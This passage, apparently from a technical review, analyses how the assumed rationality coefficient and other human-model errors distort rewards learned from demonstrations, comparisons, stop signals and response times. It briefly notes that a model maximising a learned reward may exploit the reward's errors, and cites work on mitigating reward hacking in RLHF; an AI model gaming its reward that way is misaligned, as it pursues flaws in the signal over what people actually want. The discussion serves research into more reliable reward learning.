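The study makes it plausible that a default coefficient can fail for one type of feedback and work for another, even with the same people and the same rewards. But it can't show that demonstrations are usually noisier than comparisons, since the researchers designed the demonstrations to be noisier. It also included no stop signals, so the evidence about those comes entirely from simulations.

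### Would people adopt a calibration reward?

Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to calibration, that it assumes researchers can "incept" a reward function into someone's head. They say similar calibration worked well for people using a driving simulator, but they expect it to be difficult in other settings.

The resulting error could go in either direction. Someone who has to remember that blue squares lose three points and green ones earn two may make mistakes they would never make about their own preferences, which would make the calibrated β too low. But people often don't know exactly what they want. A calibration task removes that uncertainty and any conflict between their goals, which could make β too high. The bias may also differ between feedback types, since controlling a fast-moving agent while checking a point table is presumably harder than checking the table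 with unlimited time.

The user study shows that a coefficient can transfer from one assigned reward to another, but it doesn't settle the objection, because the researchers assigned the fifth reward function too. A test would have to calibrate people on assigned rewards, infer something they really want, and check the result against evidence that doesn't depend on the same coefficient.

Ghosal and colleagues suggest that one could instead estimate β without knowing the reward, by averaging the likelihood over all candidate rewards. This would work in their grid because every candidate reward vector has length one, which fixes the scale of the reward, but it would not work with a reward model that can take any scale.

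### Demonstrations first?

Bıyık and colleagues combine demonstrations and comparisons in a method called DemPref. A person first demonstrates the task, which gives the robot a rough estimate of the reward. The robot then asks the person to compare trajectories, choosing each question for its expected information gain.

They argue that collecting demonstrations before asking questions provides at least as much information as asking the questions first. A demonstration is equally informative whenever the person gives it, because the robot doesn't influence it, but a question is more useful if the robot already has some information about the reward when choosing it. This argument is sound for a single question. It is less secure for a series, because the robot picks each question without planning for later ones, and the best individual questions may not make the best series.

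Ghosal and colleagues say their results show that the heuristic of starting with demonstrations is insufficient. This is compatible with Bıyık and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the order in which to collect a given number of demonstrations and answers, not whether a demonstration is worth the person's time. With a low enough β, another comparison may be a better use of that time. Both analyses also measure information with the robot's own model of the person. If the robot assumes the wrong β, feedback can make it more certain of the wrong reward, and its own measure will count this as a gain in information.

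An earlier version of the work, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), reports simulations with a driving task, a lunar lander and a Fetch robot arm. With one demonstration, DemPref learned about as much from 10 comparisons as a robot without a demonstration learned from 30 in the driving task, 35 with the lander and 20 with the arm. Starting with three demonstrations instead of one clearly improved learning for the lander and improved it early on for driving, but made it worse for the arm. Good demonstrations were much harder to produce for the arm, and additional poor ones made the robot more confident in the wrong reward.

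In a study with 15 people and a physical Fetch robot, participants preferred the results of one demonstration and 15 comparisons to those of five demonstrations alone. Many had struggled to control the arm. This fits the idea that how much a robot relies on demonstrations should depend on how hard the interface is to use, although the experiment did not measure anyone's β.

DemPref uses different coefficients for demonstrations and comparisons. The coefficient is 0.02 for demonstrations unless stated otherwise, and implicitly 1 for comparisons because the standard formula leaves it out. These values differ by a factor of 50, but Ghosal and colleagues list DemPref among the works that use a fixed value across all feedback types. Both values were set by hand, though.

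The value of 0.02 is also hard to interpret as a noise level. In the formula for the robot's initial belief, the probability of a reward function is proportional to the prior times exp(0.02 × the total reward of the demonstrations). The Boltzmann model would divide this by a sum over all trajectories the person could have shown, which depends on the reward function. Without that sum, the coefficient acts more like a weight on the demonstrations. Three demonstrations have three times the weight of one, even if all three contain the same mistake.

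### Later work with several feedback types

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes several ways of combining feedback types. A researcher can convert one type into another, treat all types as evidence about a shared reward, or use them for separate purposes, such as one for the objective and another for safety constraints. Conversion affects the noise model, because a demonstration converted into comparisons with other trajectories takes on the coefficient the learner uses for comparisons.

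Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) use this kind of conversion in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, where the learner treats a demonstration as a trajectory that the person prefers to random behaviour. They simulated six types of feedback in ten environments and trained a separate reward model for each type. The table compares their treatment of β with that of the other work in this section.

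| Work | Feedback types | Rationality coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | Demonstrations, comparisons, stop signals | Fitted separately for each type |
| *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* | Demonstrations, comparisons | Set by hand: 0.02 for demonstrations, implicitly 1 for comparisons |
| Metz and colleagues | Ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, comparisons of descriptions | Infinite in the baseline |
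| Baur and colleagues | Comparisons, demonstrations, ratings, stop signals | Set by hand: 5 for comparisons, 10 or 5 for demonstrations; other noise parameters for ratings and stops |
| Larian and colleagues | Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections, stop signals | One symbol for all types, taken to infinity in the analysis |

Metz and colleagues started with error-free feedback, then added noise of comparable size to each type. In two simulated walking tasks, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons became much less similar to the true reward as the noise increased. Descriptions, which assign a value to a group of similar states and actions, were more robust. The rewards learned from demonstrations were less similar to the true reward to begin with, but noise affected them less, plausibly because even a clumsy demonstration is usually better than random movement, so a learner that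 compares the two still draws the right conclusion. These results show how sensitive each learning method is to a given amount of noise, but not how noisy people are. Metz and colleagues recommend studies with human participants to find realistic noise levels.

To combine the types, they averaged the predictions of the six reward models. This matched the best single type in one environment, but in another it did no better than the average single type. Baur and colleagues argue that averaging combines models whose rewards have different scales. They instead learn one reward function from all types by adding the log-likelihoods of the feedback. In one of their grid environments, averaging separately trained models scored 54.9 and joint learning from all four types scored 100, where 100 is the performance of a policy trained on the true reward.

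Baur and colleagues present not having to choose a weight for each feedback type as an advantage. But setting the noise parameters involves much of the same choice, since a higher β has much the same effect as a larger weight. Unlike a weight, β describes something about people, so calibration could in principle determine it. Baur and colleagues note that one could infer the noise parameters along with the reward, but they set them in advance in their experiments, which used only simulated feedback.

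They also tested a learner whose assumed coefficient was far too high for one type of feedback and correct for the others. When simulated people gave comparisons with a β of 0.01 and the learner assumed 5, its performance in two grid environments fell from 100 to about 90. When they gave demonstrations with a β of 0.1 and the learner assumed 10, performance fell to 38 in one grid and 50 in the other. Performance fell further with demonstrations even though the learner had only one, along with 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals. The likelihood of a demonstration is a product over all its actions, so a β that is too high makes the learner overconfident about every step.

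## What a wrong coefficient does to the learned reward

Assuming too high a coefficient can do harm, but a wrong value is sometimes harmless. Suppose a person answers many thousands of comparisons with β = 0.5 and the learner assumes β = 5. The choices depend only on the product of β and the reward, so the learner infers rewards a tenth of their true size. The ranking of the options is still right, and a robot that maximises the learned reward does what the person wants.

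Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for demonstrations. They require the learned reward to rank every pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) as the true reward does. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model with the wrong β meets this standard, even if the person's β differs from one reward function to another, perhaps because people concentrate more when the stakes are high. But the learner can fail the standard if the model is wrong in any other way. For example, a learner that assumes the wrong discount factor for future rewards may not even learn the right optimal policy.

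The guarantee of a correct policy ranking also requires the person's β to be the same in every situation. If a driver is careful at quiet junctions and careless at busy ones, a learner that assumes a constant β may rank some policies wrongly. But if the driver tries every action sometimes and takes the best ones most often, the learned reward is still guaranteed to have the right optimal policy for the environment in which the driver gave the demonstrations.

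These results assume unlimited data from a single source, and a reward function that can take any size.

### What removes the protection

If the size of the reward is fixed, the learner can't compensate for a wrong β by scaling the reward up or down. The size is fixed in Ghosal and colleagues' grid, where every candidate reward vector has length one.

Suppose a passenger cares equally about speed and comfort. The squares of the two weights must add up to one, so each weight is about 0.71. In half of the comparisons one route is faster by one unit, and in the other half one route is more comfortable by one unit. With β = 0.5, the passenger picks the better route 59% of the time in both halves. A learner that assumes β = 5 would need both weights to be 0.07 to match these choices, but the constraint rules that out. Its best fit has one weight of 0.99 and one of 0.11, because fitting half of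 the data very badly gives a higher overall likelihood than fitting all of it fairly badly. Even with unlimited answers, the learned reward weights one feature about nine times as heavily as the other.

Underestimating β also distorts the weights, but less. If the true weights have a ratio of 3 to 1 and the true β is 5, a learner that assumes a β of 0.5 infers a ratio of about 1.5 to 1.

When a robot learns from several sources of feedback, wrong coefficients can distort the trade-offs in the learned reward, even if the reward can take any size. Suppose the robot learns about speed from comparisons with β = 2 and about safety from stop signals with β = 0.5, and the passenger cares equally about both. If the robot assumes β = 1 for both sources, it doubles the weight of speed and halves the weight of safety, so it treats speed as four times as important. More data makes it more certain of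 this wrong ratio. If it had assumed β = 4 for comparisons and β = 1 for stop signals, both coefficients would still have been wrong, but it would have halved both weights and got the trade-off right.

The size of the learned reward also matters in the last stage of RLHF, where training balances it against a penalty, weighted by τ, for moving away from the starting model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers include this penalty because a model that only maximises the learned reward may exploit its errors. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, the better one has a reward that is higher by 1, τ is 0.5 and annotators have β = 1. With the right coefficient, training raises the probability of the better answer to 88%. If the learner assumed β = 5 when fitting the reward, the learned gap is only 0.2 and the probability rises to 60%. If it assumed β = 0.2, the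 learned gap is 5 and the probability reaches 99.995%. In this setting, assuming too low a β moves the trained model further from the starting model, because it inflates the reward relative to the penalty.

Developers who tune τ also correct a constant error in β. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that developers normalise the reward model's outputs, which removes a constant factor if they scale the outputs to a standard spread.

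There is some evidence that the balance between reward and penalty affects results. In an experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), dividing the penalty weight by 2 in the second round of training, by 3 in the third and so on gave notably better results than a constant weight. Dividing the penalty weight has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying the rewards by the same numbers.

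A penalty can't correct errors in the relative rewards. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a last resort that limits the damage from a wrong reward without correcting the reward, and notes that some recent large-scale training omits it. Without a penalty, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is optimal.

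### Overconfidence after ten answers

With little data, a wrong β also distorts how certain the learner is. Suppose the learner starts with only two candidate reward functions and considers them equally likely. One gives option A a reward 1 higher than option B's, and the other does the reverse. A is actually better, and the person answers ten comparisons with β = 0.5, so each answer has a 62% chance of being right.

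In about 13% of runs, six or more of the ten answers favour B. If exactly six do, the log-odds in favour of B are 2β, because the four answers for A cancel four of those for B. A learner that assumes the correct β of 0.5 then gives the wrong reward function a probability of 73%, while one that assumes β = 5 gives it 99.995%. With a hundred answers, B wins a majority in fewer than 1% of runs, so the risk is greatest when there is little feedback.

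Both learners assign B a higher probability of being better, so both would wrongly choose B over A. Their difference in confidence matters when they have a third option. Suppose the better of A and B is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and a safe option C is worth 0.8 under both reward functions. The robot should choose A or B only if it is more than 80% sure which is better. After six answers for B, the learner with the correct coefficient chooses C and gets 0.8, while the overconfident learner chooses B and gets 0.

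The table shows each learner's average reward over all possible sets of ten answers. One learner assumes a β that is far too low, so it always chooses C.

| Assumed β | C worth 0.8 | C worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Whether overestimating or underestimating β is more harmful depends on how much the robot gives up by being cautious. Overestimating is worse if the safe option is worth 0.9, but underestimating is worse if it is worth only 0.8, because the robot then never uses what the person told it.

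A learner with the wrong β can also do better by luck. In 25% of runs, exactly six answers favour A. The overconfident learner then chooses A and earns 1, while the one with the correct β chooses C and earns 0.8. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) allows for the same possibility when a robot is wrong about which options the person had. It measures regret relative to a robot that assumes the correct options, so the regret is negative if the mistake happens to make the robot more confident in the true reward.

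Jeon and colleagues studied the coefficient for a person's choice of which type of feedback to give, and found that the true value doesn't always give the lowest regret, even on average. A learner with the correct coefficient is sure to do best on average only if its prior is also right and it acts to maximise expected reward.

### Is it safer to guess low?

Ghosal and colleagues tested the two kinds of error in simulations with one type of feedback at a time. The robot received five pieces of feedback on randomly chosen questions and then maximised its average estimate of the reward. They measured normalised regret, which is 0 if the robot does as well as it would with the true reward and 1 if it does no better than moving at random.

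When simulated people were very noisy, a robot that used a fitted β had much lower regret than one that used the default of 1, and did about as well as one that knew the true value. When people were more reliable than the default implied, all three robots did about equally well. In a further test with short-sighted demonstrators, lowering the default to 0.5 brought the results closer to those from a fitted β, and raising it to 5 made them worse. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a β that is more likely to be too low than too high when no accurate estimate is available.

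Underestimating β did increase the squared error of the learned reward. Ghosal and colleagues say this happened because adding a constant to a reward function can leave behaviour unchanged. A more likely explanation is that averaging over uncertain candidates shrinks the estimate. Suppose the true reward vector is (1, 0) and the robot assigns equal probability to two vectors of length one, 60 degrees to either side of it. Their average is (0.5, 0), which has the right direction and leads to the right behaviour but has a squared error of 0.25. The same effect may explain why underestimating β increased regret so little. The robot had to learn the value of every colour in the grid, so if all its estimates shrink together, its preferred path mostly stays the same. It might have done worse if some squares had a known value, like option C above.

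Ghosal and colleagues also offer three propositions to explain the asymmetry, but only one of the printed proofs works.

They claim that if the person always chooses the best option, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any β the learner assumes, meaning that no other reward function makes the choices more probable. A low β would then be safe with a perfect teacher. However, the proof leaves out the sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. Suppose the true rewards of A and B are 1 and 0.9, a rival reward function assigns them 1 and 0, and the person picks A. At β = 1, the true reward gives this choice a probability of 52% and the rival gives it 73%. The rival fits better at every positive, finite β. The claim is true only at the extremes. At β = 0 every reward function fits equally well, and as β goes to infinity the true one fits perfect choices as well as any other.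 The rival still ranks A above B, but it exaggerates the difference, which could lead to mistakes when the robot has to trade A's advantage against something else.

Another proposition is that the robot becomes more confident as the assumed β increases. The proof only compares β = 0 with the limit of infinite β, and confidence can rise and fall in between. If the two reward functions in the last example are the only candidates and are equally likely at first, the choice of A raises the probability of the rival to 62% when β is about 3. As β goes to infinity, the probability returns to 50% because both candidates fit the choice perfectly. A weaker claim is true for a choice between two options, where a higher β always makes the robot more certain that the chosen option is better.

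The remaining proposition, which is correct, limits the likelihood of the true reward function after a mistake. If the person picks an option that is worse than the best one by Δ, that likelihood is at most exp(−βΔ). With three or more options, it can rise with β at first, but the bound forces it towards zero as β grows.

We can also use the bound to compare the true reward function with a rival under which the person's choice was the best of n options. The rival gives that choice a probability of at least 1/n, so the mistake multiplies the odds in favour of the true reward function by at most n exp(−βΔ). For two options and a loss of Δ = 1, this factor is 0.74 at β = 1 but only 0.013 at β = 5. A learner that assumes too high a β can therefore almost rule out the true reward function after one mistake, which helps to explain the simulations.

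Underestimating β can also do harm. Suppose someone with β = 2 compares two options whose rewards differ by 1. A learner that assumes the correct β needs about four answers on average to become 99% sure which option is better, while one that assumes 0.2 needs about thirty. In Ghosal and colleagues' own experiment on choosing questions, a robot whose default β was too low undervalued reliable comparisons and asked for the wrong type of feedback. In RLHF with a fixed penalty, a low β makes the trained model move further from its starting point, as calculated above. The advice to err low makes most sense for a robot that has little feedback, can't choose its questions and would lose little by acting cautiously.

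### Errors in the whole model of the person

A wrong β is usually not the only error in a learner's model of a person. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that always assuming a Boltzmann person with β = 10 did far more harm than the simulated people's biases did when the learner knew about them. This raises the question of whether a slightly wrong model of the person can lead to a badly wrong reward.

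Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the learned reward. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true to the assumed probability of the person's actions. They prove that, however small a limit is set on this divergence, there is a possible person within that limit for whom the squared error in the reward exceeds half of its largest possible value.

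The proof requires continuous actions, such as steering angles. Given data containing a few exact angles, Hong and colleagues construct a person who, under one particular reward function, strongly favours tiny intervals around those angles. The intervals are so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes. But a learner who knew about this preference would infer that particular reward function from the data, while one who didn't would infer a very different one.

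Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial and think it is unlikely in practice. The person's habits have to match the data set exactly, and even this person would rarely produce such data because the intervals contain very little probability.

They also give a condition that rules out such cases. The logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the divergence. The condition can fail in ordinary situations. In one of their examples, on a three-by-three grid, going up is best when a reward parameter is low or high, but not in between.

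The printed proof of the bound has a gap because it treats an average over the person's actual choices as a divergence, which would require averaging over the choices the person would make under the learned reward. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound. Under the learner's model, the learned reward fits the data at least as well as the true reward, and the improvement in average log-likelihood can't exceed the divergence. The curvature then limits how far apart the two rewards can be.

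Even a valid bound may be uninformative. For example, a single reward gap might be restricted to between −1 and 1 and have a true value of 1. If the true β is 0.5 and the assumed β is 5, unlimited comparisons give a learned gap of 0.1 and a squared error of 0.81. The bound only guarantees that the squared error is below about 15, but the restriction on the gap already keeps it from exceeding 4. An upper bound on the error can also fall without the error falling at every step, so it does not establish Hong and colleagues' claim that refining the model will steadily improve the learned reward.

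Their experiments are more encouraging. In three small grid worlds, the learner inferred the reward for reaching a goal from people who underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. In the game Lunar Lander, it inferred the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged the engines or were still learning to fly. In all these tests, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

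Hong and colleagues also collected landings from ten real people, who often crashed because they didn't account properly for gravity. They trained a program to imitate these people, treated it as the true human, and gave the learner a range of human models, from a near-optimal pilot to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the error in the learned reward.

However, the learner had only one number to infer in each of these experiments, so there were few ways for it to go wrong. In the test with human data, the models also moved straight towards the correct answer, but researchers trying to improve a model don't know which direction that is. None of the experiments varied β on its own.

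Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise the use of squared distance between rewards. Two reward functions can be far apart and still rank all policies identically, as in the calculation above, where a learned gap of 0.1 instead of 1 has a large squared error but leads to the same choice. Two reward functions can also be very close and rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false, and don't establish when the curvature condition holds.

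Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. By this measure, a constant error in β causes no error in the learned reward with unlimited data. More generally, though, they conclude that very mild errors in the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the reward. Hong and colleagues' experiments don't refute this, because Skalse and Abate allow the reward to vary in many more ways than a single number can. But a theorem about what could happen doesn't establish how often real people's mistakes are of the damaging kind.

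## Noise that depends on how hard the question is

A comparison can be hard because the two options are almost equally good, or because one is much better but the difference is hard to see. The Boltzmann model accounts only for the first kind of difficulty. With a constant β, it predicts the same error rate for two pairs with the same reward gap, even if the options in one pair differ in length and those in the other differ in whether a date on the fourth page is right.

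People lose more reward from mistakes when the gap between the options is large but hard to see. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 1, they pick the better option 52% of the time. They also pick it 52% of the time with a gap of 2 if it is so hard to see that their β for that question is only 0.05. But they lose about 0.05 reward on average in the first case and 0.95 in the second.

A learner with a constant β also undervalues whatever is hard to see, as it did with speed and safety in the earlier example. Here, though, the noise varies within one feedback type, and even between answers to the same prompt. Suppose people care equally about tone and accuracy, but choose with β = 2 when answers differ in tone and with β = 0.25 when they differ in accuracy. The learner then estimates that tone matters eight times as much as accuracy.

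Factual accuracy may well be such a quality. *Human feedback is not gold standard* reports that people's preference scores under-represent factuality, and that an assertive tone changes how many factual errors they perceive. The effect of tone suggests that people often miss errors, though the scores could also under-represent factuality because people care less about facts than researchers would like.

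### Same stakes, harder to read

*Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (Witzig, 2024) tested whether complexity itself makes choices noisier by keeping the stakes fixed and making them harder to read. In the study, 300 people repeatedly chose between taking money for themselves and giving a different amount to someone else. One group saw the two amounts, while the other saw each amount as a sum to work out, such as 5 + 7 instead of 12. The group that had to work out the sums responded less to changes in the payments, as it would with a lower β.

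Witzig then gave both groups the same numbers and asked only which was larger. This question has a right answer and doesn't involve generosity, yet the group that had to do sums was again less sensitive to the differences. So the calculation made people worse at perceiving the amounts, not just less sure how generous they wanted to be.

The sums also moved choices in one direction. People who had to calculate gave money away significantly more often, and in the number task they picked the number that had been their own payment less often. Witzig explains both effects with a model in which people see the amounts imprecisely and fill in the rest from a prior expectation. In a simplified version for the number task, the probability of judging A larger than B is

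P(A) = Φ(x/n + n m/s²),

where x is the logarithm of A/B, n is the noise in perception, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of what the person expects x to be. More noise shrinks the first term, so the person responds less to the actual numbers. It also enlarges the second term, so the person leans more on the expectation.

Suppose someone slightly expects B to be larger (m = −0.1, s = 0.5) and one number is 22% larger than the other. With n = 0.1, the person is right about 98% of the time whichever number is larger. With n = 0.4, they are right 75% of the time when B is larger but 63% when A is. Lowering β could reproduce the average fall in accuracy, but not the difference between the two cases. Witzig found that the full model described the choices between self and other better than a standard random utility model, the family that includes the Boltzmann model.

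People's choices don't fit the Boltzmann model perfectly even when the options are plainly displayed numbers. Witzig cites research in which people's ability to tell two numerals apart depends strongly on their ratio. If reward is money, the Boltzmann model predicts as many mistakes in choosing between 3 and 4 euros as between 93 and 94 euros, because the difference is the same even though the ratios differ.

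This experiment tested mental arithmetic, which is very different from judging legal memos, so we can't use it to estimate how far β falls for a long answer. Witzig also mentions broader evidence on complexity from Enke and colleagues, whose work covers more than 30 experiments and relates people's uncertainty about their own decisions to how they react when the details of a problem change.

### The drift-diffusion model

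The drift-diffusion model from psychology describes how such errors arise and also predicts how long people take to decide. In the model, a person collects noisy evidence about two options until the evidence favours one strongly enough. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a simple version of the model to learn rewards.

The evidence E starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at an average rate v, while random fluctuations push it up and down. The person picks the better option if E reaches the barrier at +a first, and the worse one if it reaches the barrier at −a first. A high barrier describes a cautious person who waits for strong evidence.

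With fluctuations of unit variance per unit of time, the average of exp(−2vE) stays constant as evidence accumulates. It equals 1 at the start, so it must also equal 1 when the person decides. If P is the probability of the better option, this means

P exp(−2av) + (1 − P) exp(2av) = 1, which gives P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av)) = σ(2av).

If the drift v equals the reward gap, this is the Boltzmann formula with β = 2a. On this reading, β measures caution.

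A similar argument gives the mean decision time. Evidence grows by v per unit of time on average, so its average value at the moment of decision is v times the mean time. This average also equals aP − a(1 − P), which is a tanh(av), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The mean time is therefore a tanh(av)/v. The table shows an illustrative calculation.

| Barrier a | Drift v | Better option chosen | Mean time |
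|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 3.05 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 62% | 0.98 |

A cautious person facing a drift of 0.5 and a hasty person facing a drift of 1 are both right 73% of the time, so we can't tell them apart by their choices alone. But the cautious person takes four times as long on average. Choices determine only the product of a and v. Adding the mean response time also gives the ratio v/a, and so both a and v. Response times therefore provide some of the information missing from choices.

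However, they do not distinguish a small reward gap from one that is hard to see. The drift equals the reward gap only if people perceive every kind of gap equally well. More realistically, v = k × reward gap, where k describes how visible the difference is. A reward gap of 1 with k = 0.25 and a gap of 0.25 with k = 1 both produce the choices and times in the last row of the table. The coefficient β is then 2ak, which combines the person's caution (a) with the clarity of the question (k). A researcher who reads every slow answer as a weak preference assumes that k is constant.

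In this model, a person has to double the barrier to keep the same accuracy when the drift v halves, and the decision then takes four times as long. An accuracy of 90% takes 3.5 units of time at a drift of 0.5 and 14 units at a drift of 0.25. At a drift of zero, more time doesn't help. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly notes that people can give poor feedback on hard-to-evaluate examples even with perfect information and plenty of time.

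### Learning rewards from response times

When one option is much better, almost everyone picks it, so further choices barely reveal how much better it is. A person with a barrier of 1 picks the better option 99.8% of the time at a gap of 3 and 99.995% of the time at a gap of 5. Decision times still differ clearly, averaging 0.33 at a gap of 3 and 0.20 at a gap of 5.

Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear reward functions, the error of the usual method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the variance of their own method grows only linearly. Applying their formulas to a single repeated comparison illustrates the difference. Someone who uses only choices needs 1.8 times as many comparisons to measure a gap of 1 equally well, and about 34 times as many for a gap of 3.

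Their method starts from a simple identity. If Y is +1 when the person picks the first option and −1 otherwise, T is the decision time and a = 1, then

reward gap = average Y / average T.

To use this identity, a learner has to predict the average time for each question, and any error in the prediction carries over to the reward. If the predicted time is 10% too long, the estimated reward gap is 9% too small. Sawarni and colleagues therefore minimise a different squared error,

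(Y − (T − t) r̃ − r t)²,

where t is the predicted time, r̃ is a rough first estimate of the reward gap, and r is the final estimate. The extra term corrects for the difference between the observed and the predicted time. For a single question, minimising this expression gives

r − true gap = (r̃ − true gap) × (t − true average time) / t.

The final error is the product of two errors, so it is small when both are moderate. If r̃ is 20% too high and t is 10% too long, the final estimate is 1.8% too high.

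In synthetic and partly synthetic tests, the method outperformed both ordinary preference learning and the simpler approach based on the identity. The tests included linear rewards, small neural networks and preferences between images.

The main analysis assumes the barrier a is known. If it is unknown, the method learns the reward gap divided by a, so rewards look smaller when people are more cautious. When the method learns from choices alone, caution instead makes preferences look stronger.

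*ResponseRank*, a method by Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), makes weaker assumptions about decision time. It groups comparisons whose times should be comparable, such as those by the same annotator, and assumes only that faster answers within a group reflect larger reward gaps. The learner then has to predict how the answers in each group rank by speed, as well as the choices themselves.

Suppose an annotator answers two questions, and the learner's reward gaps in favour of the chosen options are g₁ for the faster answer and g₂ for the slower one. The likelihood is

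exp(g₁) / (exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + 1) × exp(g₂) / (exp(g₂) + 1).

The 1 in each denominator is exp(0), the term for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero. This imaginary comparison comes last in every ranking, which pushes the gaps to agree with the choices. If a group contains only one real comparison, the likelihood is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on artificial items with known rewards. They simulated choices and response times in different ways, including a drift-diffusion model, and gave each group its own random speed. The method matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% as much data. This benefit came from the information in the response times, since shuffling them removed it. However, these times were all simulated. The language experiments used agreement between annotators instead of response times, and the control tasks used a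 signal from simulated returns.

### What else takes time

Real response times depend on much more than the reward gap. Sawarni and colleagues subtract a "non-decision time" for taking in the question. They note that researchers often treat this time as constant for images, but that it may depend on the text in language tasks. They also show that small errors in it have little effect on the result, but the errors may not be small when people read long answers. If reading takes two minutes and deciding takes five seconds, a 5% error in the estimated reading time is larger than the whole decision time. An underestimate of that size would make people seem to have only weak preferences between long answers.

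Kaufmann and colleagues name the annotator's speed and the complexity of the task as confounding factors, and suggest grouping comparisons by text complexity or working session as well as by annotator. Using only the order of the response times also limits the influence of extreme values. But if an annotator answers the phone during their easiest comparison, that comparison still ranks as the slowest. Finer groups reduce some of these problems but leave fewer comparisons in each group.

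Grouping doesn't remove the confusion between small and hidden gaps. Suppose an annotator spends ten minutes checking two medical answers, discovers that one recommends a dangerous dose, and firmly prefers the other. The same annotator rejects a rude answer in five seconds. If both comparisons are in one group, the method will tend to learn a larger gap for rudeness than for the dangerous dose. When a gap is hidden, a slow judgment may even be more trustworthy than a fast one, because it suggests that the annotator checked.

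There are some data from real people. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, asked 30 people to compare mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In one version of their model, response times follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, where

log λ = c₁ × value gap + c₂.

c₁ describes how much a larger gap speeds up the answer, and c₂ describes the person's general speed. The model also treats longer attention to a criterion, such as price, as a sign that it matters more. Jiang and colleagues report that models fitted people's actual preferences better when they included both kinds of data. But the formula for time has no term for how complicated two contracts are to compare, so a confusing pair looks like a close one.

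Witzig found that having to calculate the payments affected response times more in the number task than in the choices about giving. Response times were also more closely related to what people chose in the number task. Response times may therefore be less informative about matters of taste than about questions with a right answer.

A researcher can also ask people how sure they are instead of measuring time. *Towards Uncertainty Unification* describes a robot that carries coffee over a table and could spill it on either a keyboard or headphones. Its owner values both and only weakly prefers one path, and the robot uses her stated uncertainty when it learns. Her uncertainty reflects a close decision, but someone who can't tell which path is more likely to cause a spill might report the same uncertainty, even if one spill would do much more damage than the other.

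### Estimating reliability for each question

A more direct approach to hidden gaps is to estimate how well people can judge each question and interpret their feedback accordingly. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, adjust the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator's feedback can be expected to match their true preferences. They argue that reward models put too much weight on length and on agreement with the user, and too little on factual correctness, largely because annotators lack the knowledge or resources to judge the answers. They also discuss the alternative of asking annotators only easy questions, but a developer who does this learns little about qualities that are always hard to judge.

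In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted model gave factuality more weight than existing methods did. The increase makes sense if hidden errors had pushed the weight down, but it can also go too far. In the earlier example of legal memos, a learner that assumes β = 0.25 infers a reward gap of 2, which is twice the real gap if the true β is 0.5. The estimate of reliability therefore has to come from outside the comparisons, for instance from a set of questions with verified answers.

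When several people answer the same question, their agreement gives another estimate of how hard it is. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) make each pair's influence on training depend on how much its annotators agree. They also estimate a table of error rates for each annotator, which gives the probability of each possible answer when the first option is better, when the second is better, and when they tie. The algorithm alternates between estimating the true preference for each pair and updating these tables. An annotator's reliability score is their average probability of giving the correct answer.

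Huang and colleagues say that the scores account for the difficulty of the comparisons because the algorithm estimates them together with the true preferences, but this is true only to a limited extent. If annotators split evenly on a pair, the algorithm gives both answers similar probabilities of being right, so neither side's estimated reliability falls much. But in the model, an annotator's error rates depend only on the true preference, not on how hard the question is. Suppose one team judges only legal memos and is right 65% of the time, while an equally skilled team judges only emails and is right 95% of the time. The algorithm would rate the memo team as less reliable.

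Agreement is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) sorts disagreements in preference data into ten categories and finds that most come from factors such as vague tasks or the style of the answers. If half the annotators like short answers and half like long ones, the disagreement reflects taste, and treating it as noise would discard information about what people want. Annotators can also agree because they all missed the same error. If none of them notices a wrong date, they may all prefer the answer that contains it.

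### Noise tied to features of the options

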